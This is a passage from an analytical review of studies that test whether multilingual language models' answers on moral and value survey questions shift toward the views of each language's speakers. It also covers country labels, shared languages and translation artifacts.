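In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 13 questions that appear in both surveys. Each asks how justifiable an action is, such as cheating on taxes or getting a divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the wording from each country's interviews, and the model answered each question ten times per language. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. The model's score for Ukraine, for example, gives 54% of the weight to its answers in Ukrainian and 46% to those in Russian.

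The answers differed considerably between languages, but languages with similar answers did not generally belong to the same family. *Clash of Languages* reports a comparable result for political topics, where the pairs of languages with the most similar patterns came from different civilisations.

Vicario and colleagues then compared the model's answers for each country with the answers of people there, using both the correlation across questions and the average difference in points. On both measures, the model matched English-speaking and Western European countries best.

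They also tested whether the model keeps countries as far apart as the surveys do. For two countries with $n$ questions in common, they calculated

$$d(c_1, c_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_{c_1,i} - v_{c_2,i})^2},$$

where $v_{c,i}$ is country $c$'s average answer to question $i$, once with people's answers and once with the model's. They divided the countries into WEIRD ones (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. In the model's answers, the two groups were closer together than in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

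Part of this shrinkage follows from the design. Seven countries, from Morocco to Iraq, used only Arabic questionnaires, so the model's answers for all seven are identical. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's answers for Kenya can hardly differ from those for Britain, even if Kenyans and Britons disagree. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) adds country labels, which allow different answers for countries that share a language. But shared languages probably don't explain all of the shrinkage, because WEIRD countries moved closer to much of the rest of the world, including many countries that share no language with the West.

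### Four kinds of moral question

Vicario and colleagues sorted the questions by how the mismatch between the model and people varied across countries, which produced four groups.

| Group | Actions | The model compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Claiming benefits without entitlement, avoiding fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter in most countries, with nearly the same answer in every language |
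| Personal morality | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Fairly close in WEIRD countries, apparently more permissive elsewhere |
| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Mixed in WEIRD countries, more permissive elsewhere |
| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more permissive, with larger differences between countries |

On civic rules, the model's answers were close to 1 almost everywhere. People in several non-WEIRD countries also condemn these actions strongly, so this doesn't make the model especially Western. A more likely cause is preference tuning, which could easily train a model never to condone fraud, whatever the language.

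Personal morality accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups of countries, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the mismatch on this topic. Vicario and colleagues describe the model in one passage as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere they write that its answers cluster in the range typical of WEIRD countries, where people accept these behaviours more, which would make the model more permissive than people elsewhere. The appendix supports the second reading, because it subtracts the model's answer from the survey's, so a negative difference means that the model is more permissive. "More restrictive" therefore looks like a misreading of the minus sign.

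A model's answers can stay close to Western ones in every language and still move toward the views of each language's speakers. Suppose people in some country rate divorce 2 and Westerners rate it 7, while a model answers 7 in English and 5 in the country's language. The model's answers differ by only two points where the two populations differ by five, but asking in the local language still brought the model two points closer to the people there. Vicario and colleagues don't report how well the model's English answers match each country's surveys, so the study can't show whether asking in the local language brings answers closer to them. The existing data would be enough to test this, since the model also answered the questions in English.

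The public-order result is less certain. The paper reports a consistent shift outside the WEIRD countries in its results section, but no strong or systematic distortion along cultural lines in its discussion. The group average also combines attitudes that don't necessarily go together, since a population can accept prostitution and reject the death penalty.

People in nearly all countries reject political violence, while the model's answers ranged from the middle of the scale to the extremes. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on how severe the model takes the violence to be, and a translation could easily change that. Only one question covers this topic, with ten answers per language, whereas Libovický found that averages took about 100 samples to stabilize. I wouldn't read much about culture into this result.

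### Imagined interviews in Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, the prompt describes a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, and the model writes a short summary of each interview. The prompt doesn't name a country, so only its language suggests where these citizens live.

The researchers wrote five wordings for each of 35 survey topics and combined them with ten versions of the instructions, making 1,750 prompts. They gave each model 300 of these prompts in each of four languages (Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese). GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. If seven citizens accept divorce and three don't, the model's score on divorce is 0.7.

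Closeness to a country is the rank correlation between these scores and the share of its people in favour of each topic. A value of 1 means that both rank the topics in the same order, even if the model overstates support for every topic.

The highest scores were around 0.4, while most of the countries in the study correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95. The two measures use slightly different kinds of correlation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models were much further from any country than the countries are from each other. The high correlations between countries also make the second condition hard to test, because a model that matched Danes well would match Americans fairly well too.

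The six models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o). In all four languages, the Gemma models that did better on tests of the language also matched people's values more closely. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English. Danish and Portuguese showed no significant relationship, and in Dutch the more capable models matched people significantly worse. The researchers suggest that language skill may help up to a point, after which other factors matter more. But with only three models per family, a single unusual model can create or reverse a trend.

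A model's self-consistency predicted how close its answers were to the surveys better than its language skill did. Self-consistency was the correlation between a model's scores when it was asked about the same topic in different words. Repeated samples of survey respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent than that in every language.

Noise alone could produce this relationship. If a model's scores are a stable set of opinions plus random error, then roughly

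$$\text{observed correlation} \approx \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{self-consistency}}.$$

If a model's stable opinions correlate with those of Danes at 0.5, its observed score is about 0.22 when its self-consistency is 0.2 and about 0.39 when its self-consistency is 0.6. The model would seem much more Danish in the second case, although its underlying opinions were the same. The regression therefore controls for self-consistency when it estimates the effect of language skill.

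### Closer to the United States or to the speakers?

Models were sometimes closer to Americans than to the people of the countries where the prompt language is native. This was true of five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Even in English, all six matched Americans better than they matched English-speaking countries as a whole.

So most of the models fail the second condition in Dutch. The amount of training text is unlikely to explain the difference between Dutch and Danish, because models have probably read more Dutch. In Danish, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Gemma leaned towards the United States, while later models did so less. In Dutch, the lean was weaker in larger Gemma models.

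The result for Portuguese is better because the models didn't lean towards Americans, but this doesn't show that they leaned towards Portuguese speakers. The researchers compared the models with Portugal and Brazil separately and report no overall preference for either. As the Gemma models got larger, their Portuguese answers came closer to every population compared, including Americans. GPT-4 Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o did only about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Self-consistency followed much the same pattern, so less noise in the answers would explain most of these changes. However, the researchers found a larger improvement for Portuguese and Brazilian opinion than for world opinion, which less noise alone wouldn't explain.

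None of these comparisons tests the first condition. That would require checking whether the models match Danes' answers better when asked in Danish than when asked in English.

A model's answers can also resemble those it gives about the United States without matching Americans' real answers particularly well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared four models with a survey of everyday behaviour in 90 societies. When the prompt named no society, three models' answers were closest to the ones they gave about the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But in a ranking of the societies by how closely their survey answers matched these default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

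### Moral foundations in eight languages

Aksoy gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The scores varied considerably between languages and models.

A model's scores can vary with the prompt language without matching the culture of the people who speak it. People in 19 countries have answered the same questionnaire, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average care score across English, French, Spanish and Russian, 4.70, is higher than the average in any of those countries. The highest human average was 4.38, in Egypt.

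GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower score, 4.07, is harder to judge because it averages the model's scores in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. People in Japan had the lowest average for care, at 3.03, while those in the four Arabic-speaking countries averaged between 4.01 and 4.38, higher than in any of the five Spanish-speaking countries (3.62 to 3.84). The combined average can't show whether the model scored lower in Japanese than in Spanish and higher in Arabic, as it would if its answers followed the surveys.

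Of the six concerns, purity rises most clearly with a country's cultural distance from the United States. People averaged 2.51 in Ireland and 4.19 in Egypt. But purity scores are also the least comparable between countries. People with the same overall concern for purity respond differently to some statements depending on where they live, particularly one about treating the body like a temple. Even a perfect match on purity would therefore be hard to interpret as cultural adaptation.

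The average scores for groups of languages show a gap but don't meet either condition. The models also answered in English, so comparing each language's scores with the human averages could test both conditions for Arabic, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

### Comparing local-language answers with English ones

The best evidence on the first condition comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. The researchers put 144 World Values Survey questions to eight models in English and in the official translations. They covered ten countries where the survey had used only one language, such as China, Germany, Japan and Chile. Instead of choosing an answer, the model gave a percentage for each option, which the researchers compared with the percentages among real respondents:

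$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{W}{\text{number of options} - 1}.$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results for China and Germany for prompts without a country label.

| Model | China: English → Chinese prompt | Germany: English → German prompt |
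|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.815 → 0.853 | 0.847 → 0.877 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 → 0.860 | 0.883 → 0.880 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.817 → 0.850 | 0.854 → 0.872 |
| Average of all eight | 0.812 → 0.837 | 0.841 → 0.861 |

Using the local language brought answers closer to the country's survey results in over 82% of 240 comparisons, though in some of these the prompt also told the model which country to represent or gave it examples of real answers. The gains were small, and the average for China was equivalent to about 0.2 points on a ten-point question. The paper also notes that Durmus and colleagues found no such gain in 2023 when they translated questions for Claude into Russian, Chinese and Turkish.

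Once the prompt named the country, switching to that country's language added almost nothing to the score of GPT-5, the newest model. When an English prompt told GPT-5 to answer as a member of the country's population, its score rose to 0.895 for China and 0.913 for Germany. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised the China score to 0.898, and translating it into German left the Germany score unchanged.

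The reported scores don't test the second condition, because they compare Chinese answers only with China and German answers only with Germany.

The format of the question may also matter. Dividing 100% among the options is close to predicting how a population would answer, and a question in Chinese is a good reason to predict Chinese people's answers. The imagined interviews encourage a similar prediction. When Vicario and colleagues asked for a rating, or Aksoy asked how well a statement described the respondent, the model had to give a single view of its own. A model could predict what Chinese people tend to think about divorce without giving that view when asked for its own opinion in Chinese. Gains on tasks that resemble prediction are therefore weaker evidence about the model's own judgments.

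In the 90-society survey, the researchers also asked each model to predict how people in a named society would rate behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper in particular situations, on average, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For 16 societies, prompting in the local survey language instead of English reduced the average error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, depending on the model. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so weak language skills probably don't explain the small effect.

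Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing the looser version of the second condition. This study paired each of four societies (Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey) with each of their four languages, and AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Egyptians and Americans. In each experiment, two of the four models behaved as we would expect if prompting in a language moved answers toward the views of its speakers.

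## One language spoken in many countries

To compare a model's Arabic answers with survey results, researchers have to decide which country's results to use. Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans all speak Arabic, but they don't hold the same views. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries using the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. It counts people as finding an action justifiable if they rate it 8, 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

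| Language | Share who find divorce justifiable |
|---|---|
| Arabic | Egypt 17%, Morocco 33% |
| Spanish | Mexico 30%, Spain 58% |
| English | Nigeria 5%, United States 38%, United Kingdom 63% |

On this question, Moroccans are much closer to Mexicans than to Egyptians. Some of the gap between Egypt and Morocco could reflect timing, since the interviews took place in 2018 and 2021 and attitudes can change quickly. In Britain, for example, acceptance of casual sex rose from 27% to 42% between 2018 and 2022. But timing can't explain the 58-point gap between Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

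A prompt in English with no country label leaves the model to guess the country. If $c$ is a country where people use language $\ell$, the earlier formula for writers becomes

$$p(\text{answer} \mid q, \ell) = \sum_c p(c \mid \ell)\; p(\text{answer} \mid q, c).$$

Suppose a model estimates acceptance of divorce by averaging the true rates for Nigeria (5%), the United States (38%) and the United Kingdom (63%). Its estimate would be about 35%, which is 3 points from the American rate, 28 from the British and 30 from the Nigerian. A researcher would probably conclude that the model has American values, although it gives the three countries equal weight and is close to the American rate only because that rate is in the middle.

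How a study weights countries also matters. *Clash of Languages* combined the survey's countries into one value per language, weighted by native speakers. For English, that makes the human baseline mostly American and nearly leaves out Nigerians, most of whom learn English as a second language. The writers of a model's training text may be spread across countries in still other proportions.

To avoid this problem, *Self-Alignment* (2024) used only languages whose speakers live mainly in one country or a small region, and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) preferred languages that are "relatively" exclusive to one country. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results may not carry over to English, Spanish or Arabic, which are much weaker indicators of a speaker's country.

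### Several languages in one country, and second languages

Many countries also have more than one language. For example, the World Values Survey's 2020 questionnaire for Singapore exists in Chinese, English and Malay. Each of these languages has far more speakers outside Singapore, so using one doesn't show that someone is Singaporean.

A country label can also cover people with different values. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) therefore sorted ten countries into "single-culture" and "multi-culture" groups by ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. But views can differ by region even where people share a language and a state. King's College London found that 48% of people in Northern Ireland consider divorce justifiable, compared with 62% in England and 67% in Scotland.

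People also write to models in languages other than their own. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed conversations from 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. The share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to be higher than the estimated share of the population that knows English in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and was generally lower in Europe and the Americas. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

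Early users may have been better educated than their compatriots and so more likely to know English. Model quality probably mattered too, because people rarely used languages in which models did badly on a standard test. In *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (2024), people learning to program said that English got them better results, although they could express themselves more easily in their native language. Models have improved in many languages since then, so the share of English may have fallen.

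The prompt language is a poor guide to a person's values because people can use different languages for different topics. A student in Cairo might ask about code in English and about a family quarrel in Arabic while holding the same values in both conversations.

### Adding a country to the language

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* is the most direct test of what a country label adds. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 pairs of language and country. Arabic was paired with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; and English with Britain, Kenya and the United States. The other four languages had one country each: French with Canada, Hindi with India, Russian with Russia and Chinese with China.

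Each question had four versions. One mentioned no country, and another opened with a sentence such as "I am from Egypt." The remaining two told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked it how someone from Egypt would answer. The researchers compared every answer with the one the same model gave in English without a label:

$$\text{gain} = d(\text{unlabelled English answer}, \text{people}) - d(\text{new answer}, \text{people}).$$

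The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, and a positive gain means the new answer is closer to people's answers. For prompts with a label, "people" means those who took the survey in the prompt's language in the labeled country. For prompts without one, it means everyone who took the survey in the prompt's language, so Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans are pooled.

| Model | Language alone | + "I am from..." | + answer as if from there | + predict someone's answer |
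|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt language shifted the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but it left three of the four models slightly further from the speakers' answers than they were in English. Adding "I am from..." in the same language improved every model's score by 0.012 to 0.028 over language alone. Even with both, Qwen scored slightly worse than it did in English with no country label. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, where this did no better than asking the model to answer as if from the country.

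The gains look small partly because each model had to pick one option, while people's answers are spread across the scale. On the divorce question, the answer closest on average to people's ratings in the unweighted counts for Egypt in the World Values Survey (2023) is 5, but its average distance from those ratings is still 0.24 on the same 0-to-1 scale. In the counts for Mexico in the World Values Survey (2024), the best answer is also 5, with an average distance of 0.32. Even the best possible model would therefore give the same answer for both countries and still be some distance from people's ratings in each. GPT-5.4's average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it predicted people's answers, which may be a large part of the improvement that was possible.

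The experiment has no English prompts about Egypt or Mexico, so for these countries it can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of combining it with the local language. Comparing the English-speaking countries does isolate the label, because only the country changes. When GPT-5.4 predicted people's answers, the gain was 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Across models, Kenya was consistently among the countries with the largest gains. The researchers suggest that Britain and the United States gained little because they needed less adjustment. If so, an English prompt with no label works better for Britons and Americans than for Kenyans.

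Together, the prompt language and a country label can also identify a group that neither identifies alone. French alone suggests France, and "Canada" alone suggests English speakers, but a French prompt from someone in Canada suggests French-speaking Canadians. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.018 from the combination.

Across the three Arabic-speaking countries, asking for a prediction produced average gains of 0.036 (Claude) to 0.121 (Gemini), some of the largest in the study. However, these gains don't show that the models can distinguish between the three countries. A model with one general picture of a religious, traditional Arab society would also move closer to the answers of Egyptians, Jordanians and Moroccans. GPT-5.4 made at least one mistake that this picture could explain. It predicted that Moroccans are less optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they are slightly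 more optimistic. A better test would be whether a model's predictions for Morocco match Moroccans' answers more closely than its predictions for Egypt do.

### Asking for advice in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas instead of survey questions, which people rarely ask chatbots. Each dilemma ended with "What should I do?" In one, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career after the wedding. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

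The four conditions are prompts in English or the local language, each with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." The audit ran English prompts without such a sentence only for Nigeria, where English counts as the local language, and for the United States, whose average of 4.23 is the baseline. The table shows averages for six of the nine non-US countries and for all nine together.

| Country and language | Local language, no label | Local language + label | English + label |
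|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China (Chinese) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| **All nine countries** | **3.94** | **3.74** | **3.71** |

Compared with the American baseline, the local language alone lowered the average by 0.29, the country label alone by 0.52, and the two together by 0.49. Translating the prompt therefore made almost no difference on average once it named the country.

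This average hides the opposite effects on Claude and Gemini mentioned earlier. With the same label, using the local language instead of English changed Claude's scores by −0.144 and Gemini's by +0.139, while GPT-5.4's change of +0.094 was not significant. Gemini's result (p = .034) would not be significant after a standard correction for running three tests, and Claude's (p = .017) would be borderline.

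The Hindi and Spanish results would fit models using language as a clue to the country. Most Hindi speakers live in India, and Hindi prompts produced nearly all of the shift without mentioning India. Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries, and advice in Spanish stayed close to the English baseline until the prompt mentioned Mexico. But Chinese and Japanese are also concentrated in a few places, and adding the country label still lowered the score by 0.45 for Chinese and 0.27 for Japanese. With ten dilemmas and three models, each country's figure is based on only 30 replies, so these contrasts could easily be due to chance.

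All the prompts for Nigeria were in English, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of language from that of the label. They do show the effect of the label alone, which lowered the score by about 0.4. The raters knew which country each user came from, which could have influenced their scores, and the results for Nigeria provide a rough check on this. The unlabelled prompts for Nigeria and the United States were identical, and the advice scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, so in this case knowing the country made little difference.

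The scoring has other weaknesses. The two rater models' scores correlated at only 0.575, and both raters may share the biases of the models they rated. They may also have counted the formal style of a language such as Hindi as deference, which would affect any comparison between languages.

The audit's best-known result is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the users' societies, but the survey items behind this figure are mislabelled. The audit uses question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but in the World Values Survey questionnaire that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The items labelled authority, gender roles and obedience are about confidence in the government, confidence in universities, and whether men make better business executives. Only the item on religion matches its label. Japan scores the maximum of 5.00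 on the supposed divorce item and Germany scores 2.35, although more Germans (57%) than Japanese (42%) find divorce justifiable in the figures from King's College London.

The 0.76 figure is therefore unreliable, and so is the claim that models treat Japanese users as more group-minded than they are. The mistake doesn't affect the comparisons between languages and labels, because they don't use these items.

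### When language is the only clue

Testing language without a country label is useful in practice because people seldom state their nationality when they ask a chatbot, for example, whether to leave an unhappy marriage. The language is often the only sign of where they live. An experiment that adds "I am from Morocco" to every prompt tests something that most users never write.

The language of a prompt can also carry useful context. On the culturally grounded tasks in *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy was 36.40% when the prompts were translated into English, 8.08% lower than with the original prompts. These tasks test competence, not values, and some of the drop may come from details lost in translation. Still, models usually do better in English, so the drop suggests that the original language helped.

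These arguments support using language-only prompts to find out what answers users receive, but they don't show that an answer in Arabic suits the Moroccan or Egyptian who asked. On the survey questions, language alone changed the models' answers but didn't bring most of them closer to the speakers' own, so language isn't a good clue to a user's views even when the model has no better one.

A wrong guess about a user's country can also do harm. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that people may look for the wrong agencies or overlook rights they have if a chatbot assumes they live where their language is dominant. A Spanish speaker in Chicago who asks about unpaid wages needs the rules for Illinois, not Spain or Mexico. They can check a labour law against an official source, but they have no comparable way to notice that advice about a marriage or a parent's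 wishes was based on another country.

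## Separating the effect of language from the effect of translation

Most of the experiments described so far used questions translated from English. If a model answers differently in Spanish, the cause could be the language itself or the wording of that particular translation. In the second case, the difference is a translation artifact, and it could shrink, grow or disappear with another translation.

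### How a translation can change an answer

In surveys of people, the translation of one phrase can greatly change the answers. In 2001, 99% of Vietnamese respondents to the World Values Survey favoured army rule, but a few years later only a third did. Writing for Good Authority in 2014, the sociologist Charles Kurzman attributed the drop to a change of translation. The 2001 questionnaire had asked about "the role of the military", so people who answered "good" may have meant only that they approved of the army. Kurzman could not find the later Vietnamese wording, but both Iranian versions are available. Five sixths of Iranians approved of "strong government" in 2000, and a third approved of "military government" in 2007.

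A model given the 2001 Vietnamese question would probably seem much more authoritarian in Vietnamese than in English. Its Vietnamese answers could still be fairly compared with those of Vietnamese people who had answered the same wording, as in studies that use the survey's official translations. But we could learn nothing about the model's values from the gap between its Vietnamese and English answers.

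A single word can also change the question if it has a different religious or legal sense. Rudnev (2016), in *"Church attendance" question in WVS-5*, checked nine translations of a question that was meant to ask people in Islamic societies about praying. Only two clearly asked about praying, while the other seven asked about going to a mosque or were ambiguous. In another survey, 46% of people in China and 15% in the United States said they would take a refugee into their home. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *Lost in Translation*, a blog post about that survey, the Chinese word for "refugee" covers anyone who has been through a calamity, so it doesn't necessarily suggest a foreigner.

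A translation can keep the facts but change the register. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit user who asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. The Polish translation used a much coarser verb for "sleep with". If a model blames this person more in Polish, it may be reacting to the coarser verb.

The labels on a rating scale affect the answers to every question that uses it. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013), in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*, had 218 Dutch speakers rate 16 unrelated statements. People chose the ends of the scale an average of 4.4 times when the labels were "completely agree" and "completely disagree", but 3.1 times with "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". "Completely" is the more familiar word in Dutch, although it is also the stronger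 one and so might be expected to make people choose the ends less often.

Not every difference in labels matters, though. In *Is there a Single Best Way how to Word a Typical English...*, Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,010 people one of four German versions of such a scale and found almost no systematic differences. Models might be more sensitive to familiar labels than people, since their training rewards them for predicting common phrases. On a questionnaire like the MFQ-2, a more familiar top label could make a model seem to endorse all six moral concerns more strongly in one language.

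Even a perfect translation can leave a scenario culturally odd. In one dilemma, a software engineer named Timmy has promised to officiate at a friend's wedding. This is an ordinary promise in the United States, but in many countries only an official or a member of the clergy can marry people. Readers there may wonder what Timmy has promised to do and how serious it would be to miss the wedding.

### Checking a translation by translating it back

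The most common check is back-translation, in which a second translator translates the text back and researchers compare the result with the original. It catches many changes of meaning. In an example from Behr and Hanke (2019), a German questionnaire item about campaigning for social movements and charities came back as "election campaigning", which revealed the mistake.

Back translation can also hide mistakes. The phrase "downhearted and depressed" came back from German as "low and depressed", which looks fine, but the German version had used *depressiv*, which suggests the clinical condition. Behr found in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) that the method raises some false alarms and, more importantly, misses many problems.

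Some experiments with models now automate the check. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) used a translation model to produce 32 candidate translations of each question, then translated each candidate back into English four times. From the five candidates closest to the original, it kept the one whose back-translations varied least. This guards against garbled questions. It may also favour literal translations, which are easy to reverse but not always what a native speaker would write. For example, *fortement d'accord* comes back reliably as "strongly agree", although *tout à fait d'accord* is more idiomatic French.

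### A second translation

Survey organisations often begin with two independent translations. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes a procedure in which a reviewer and the translators then combine them into one. Researchers testing a model can learn more by keeping both and giving the model each version. If the model's answers differ from its English answers with only one translation, the wording of that translation is the likely cause. A difference that appears with both is not an accident of one translation, but it could still come from a problem that any translation would have, such as a word with no equivalent.

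Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated the effects of language and translation using the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Five models answered it four times each in English, Spanish and French. The researchers used the questionnaire's official translations and then new machine translations by DeepL, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish items differently.

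With the official versions, 13 of the 30 differences between languages persisted when the researchers varied the mix of questions, and 12 of those 13 also persisted with the new translations. This is good evidence that most of the larger differences did not come from errors in the official versions.

The researchers also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back. The table shows how far each model's economic score in Spanish was to the right (positive) or left (negative) of its English score.

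| Model | Official version | New translation | Reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | −1.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | +0.25 | −1.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.19 | −1.56 |

Rewording removed the largest shift and created three new ones. This is probably partly because rewording the English questionnaire moved four models' English scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. An unusual phrase in the original can create a gap between languages, just as a bad translation can.

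Results on the social axis were more stable. The four models newer than GPT-3.5 were all more libertarian in Spanish and French than in English on all three versions of the questionnaire. Some of these 24 differences are tiny, and they are not independent, because each model's English answers are the baseline for both languages. But it would be surprising if accidents of wording had produced 24 differences in the same direction.

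Native datasets contain no translated questions, and Farid and colleagues still found differences between languages on theirs. But each language then has different dilemmas, which may not be equally hard, and the instructions and answer options usually still need translating.

### Moral content in 50,000 translated posts

Skórski's study tests whether the moral content of a text survives translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 51,744 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish. People had already labelled the originals for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

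One test used a program that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, where 1 is the maximum and unrelated pairs score about 0.30.

In another test, simple classifiers learned to detect each moral concern in the English posts and in the Polish ones. Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores were typically only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in Polish. On Reddit, for example, the score for care fell from 0.850 in English to 0.843 in Polish.

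The largest overall losses were for authority, 0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter. Skórski attributes them to differences in how Poles express authority, not to translation errors. This is hard to establish from these data because every post was translated from English and kept its English label. Polish readers might have labelled some of the posts differently, and Skórski notes that the study can't measure this.

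The result is encouraging for detecting moral language in Polish text, but it doesn't guarantee that a model would reach the same verdicts on the translated posts as on the originals. A classifier only has to detect that a post is about care or loyalty, while a verdict depends on who deserves blame and how much. The Polish classifier also learned from translated posts, so if the translator had made every post coarser, the classifier could have adapted and scored just as well. A model asked to judge the writers might have blamed them more.

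Experiments in English alone show how easily verdicts change while the content stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited 2,939 stories from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had four models judge every version. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is about as often as verdicts changed when a model judged the same unedited story again (4–13%). Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's typical language, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories and found that all preserved the central conflict.

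Translating a forum post into another language often removes the informal style that marks it as a forum post. A Chinese version may read like a neutral case description where the English reads like a Reddit confession, and that difference alone could change the verdict. A high similarity score would not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues nevertheless found larger effects on stories whose translations were more similar to the originals, and they take this as evidence against translation artifacts.

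### Finding a model's neutral point

*Clash of Languages*, by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, is the largest attempt to compare the effects of language, model and wording. It covers 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages and 14 political topics, for a total of 2,464 combinations. It measures which way a model leans when it is supposed to be neutral, rather than asking the model for its opinions.

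For each combination, such as Gemini writing in Thai about immigration, the measurement works as follows:

1. The model writes ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, all in response to different prompts in the same language.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, $x$.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the ten passages for the position from the ten against it. This gives a weight for each number, and the weights form a list $\beta$.
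4. The classifier then scores each neutral passage with $s(x) = 2\sigma(x \cdot \beta) - 1$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the passage resembles the case for, and a score near −1 means that it resembles the case against.
5. The researchers repeat this with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and average them. The average for the ten neutral passages is the *neutral point*.

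Since the model writes both sides, the measurement uses no outside standard of left and right. But the neutral point can move even when the neutral passages stay the same. If a model writes a milder case for immigration in Thai than in English, the same neutral text will look closer to that case in Thai.

In English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, the classifier's average score for each topic correlated moderately well with human readers' ratings (0.51 to 0.77). Nobody checked the other 12 languages this way.

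The researchers then divided the variation in the scores among its possible sources.

| Source | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between passages on the same topic by the same model in the same language | 88.0% |
| Language, including effects that depend on the topic | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, including effects that depend on language or topic | 1.4% |

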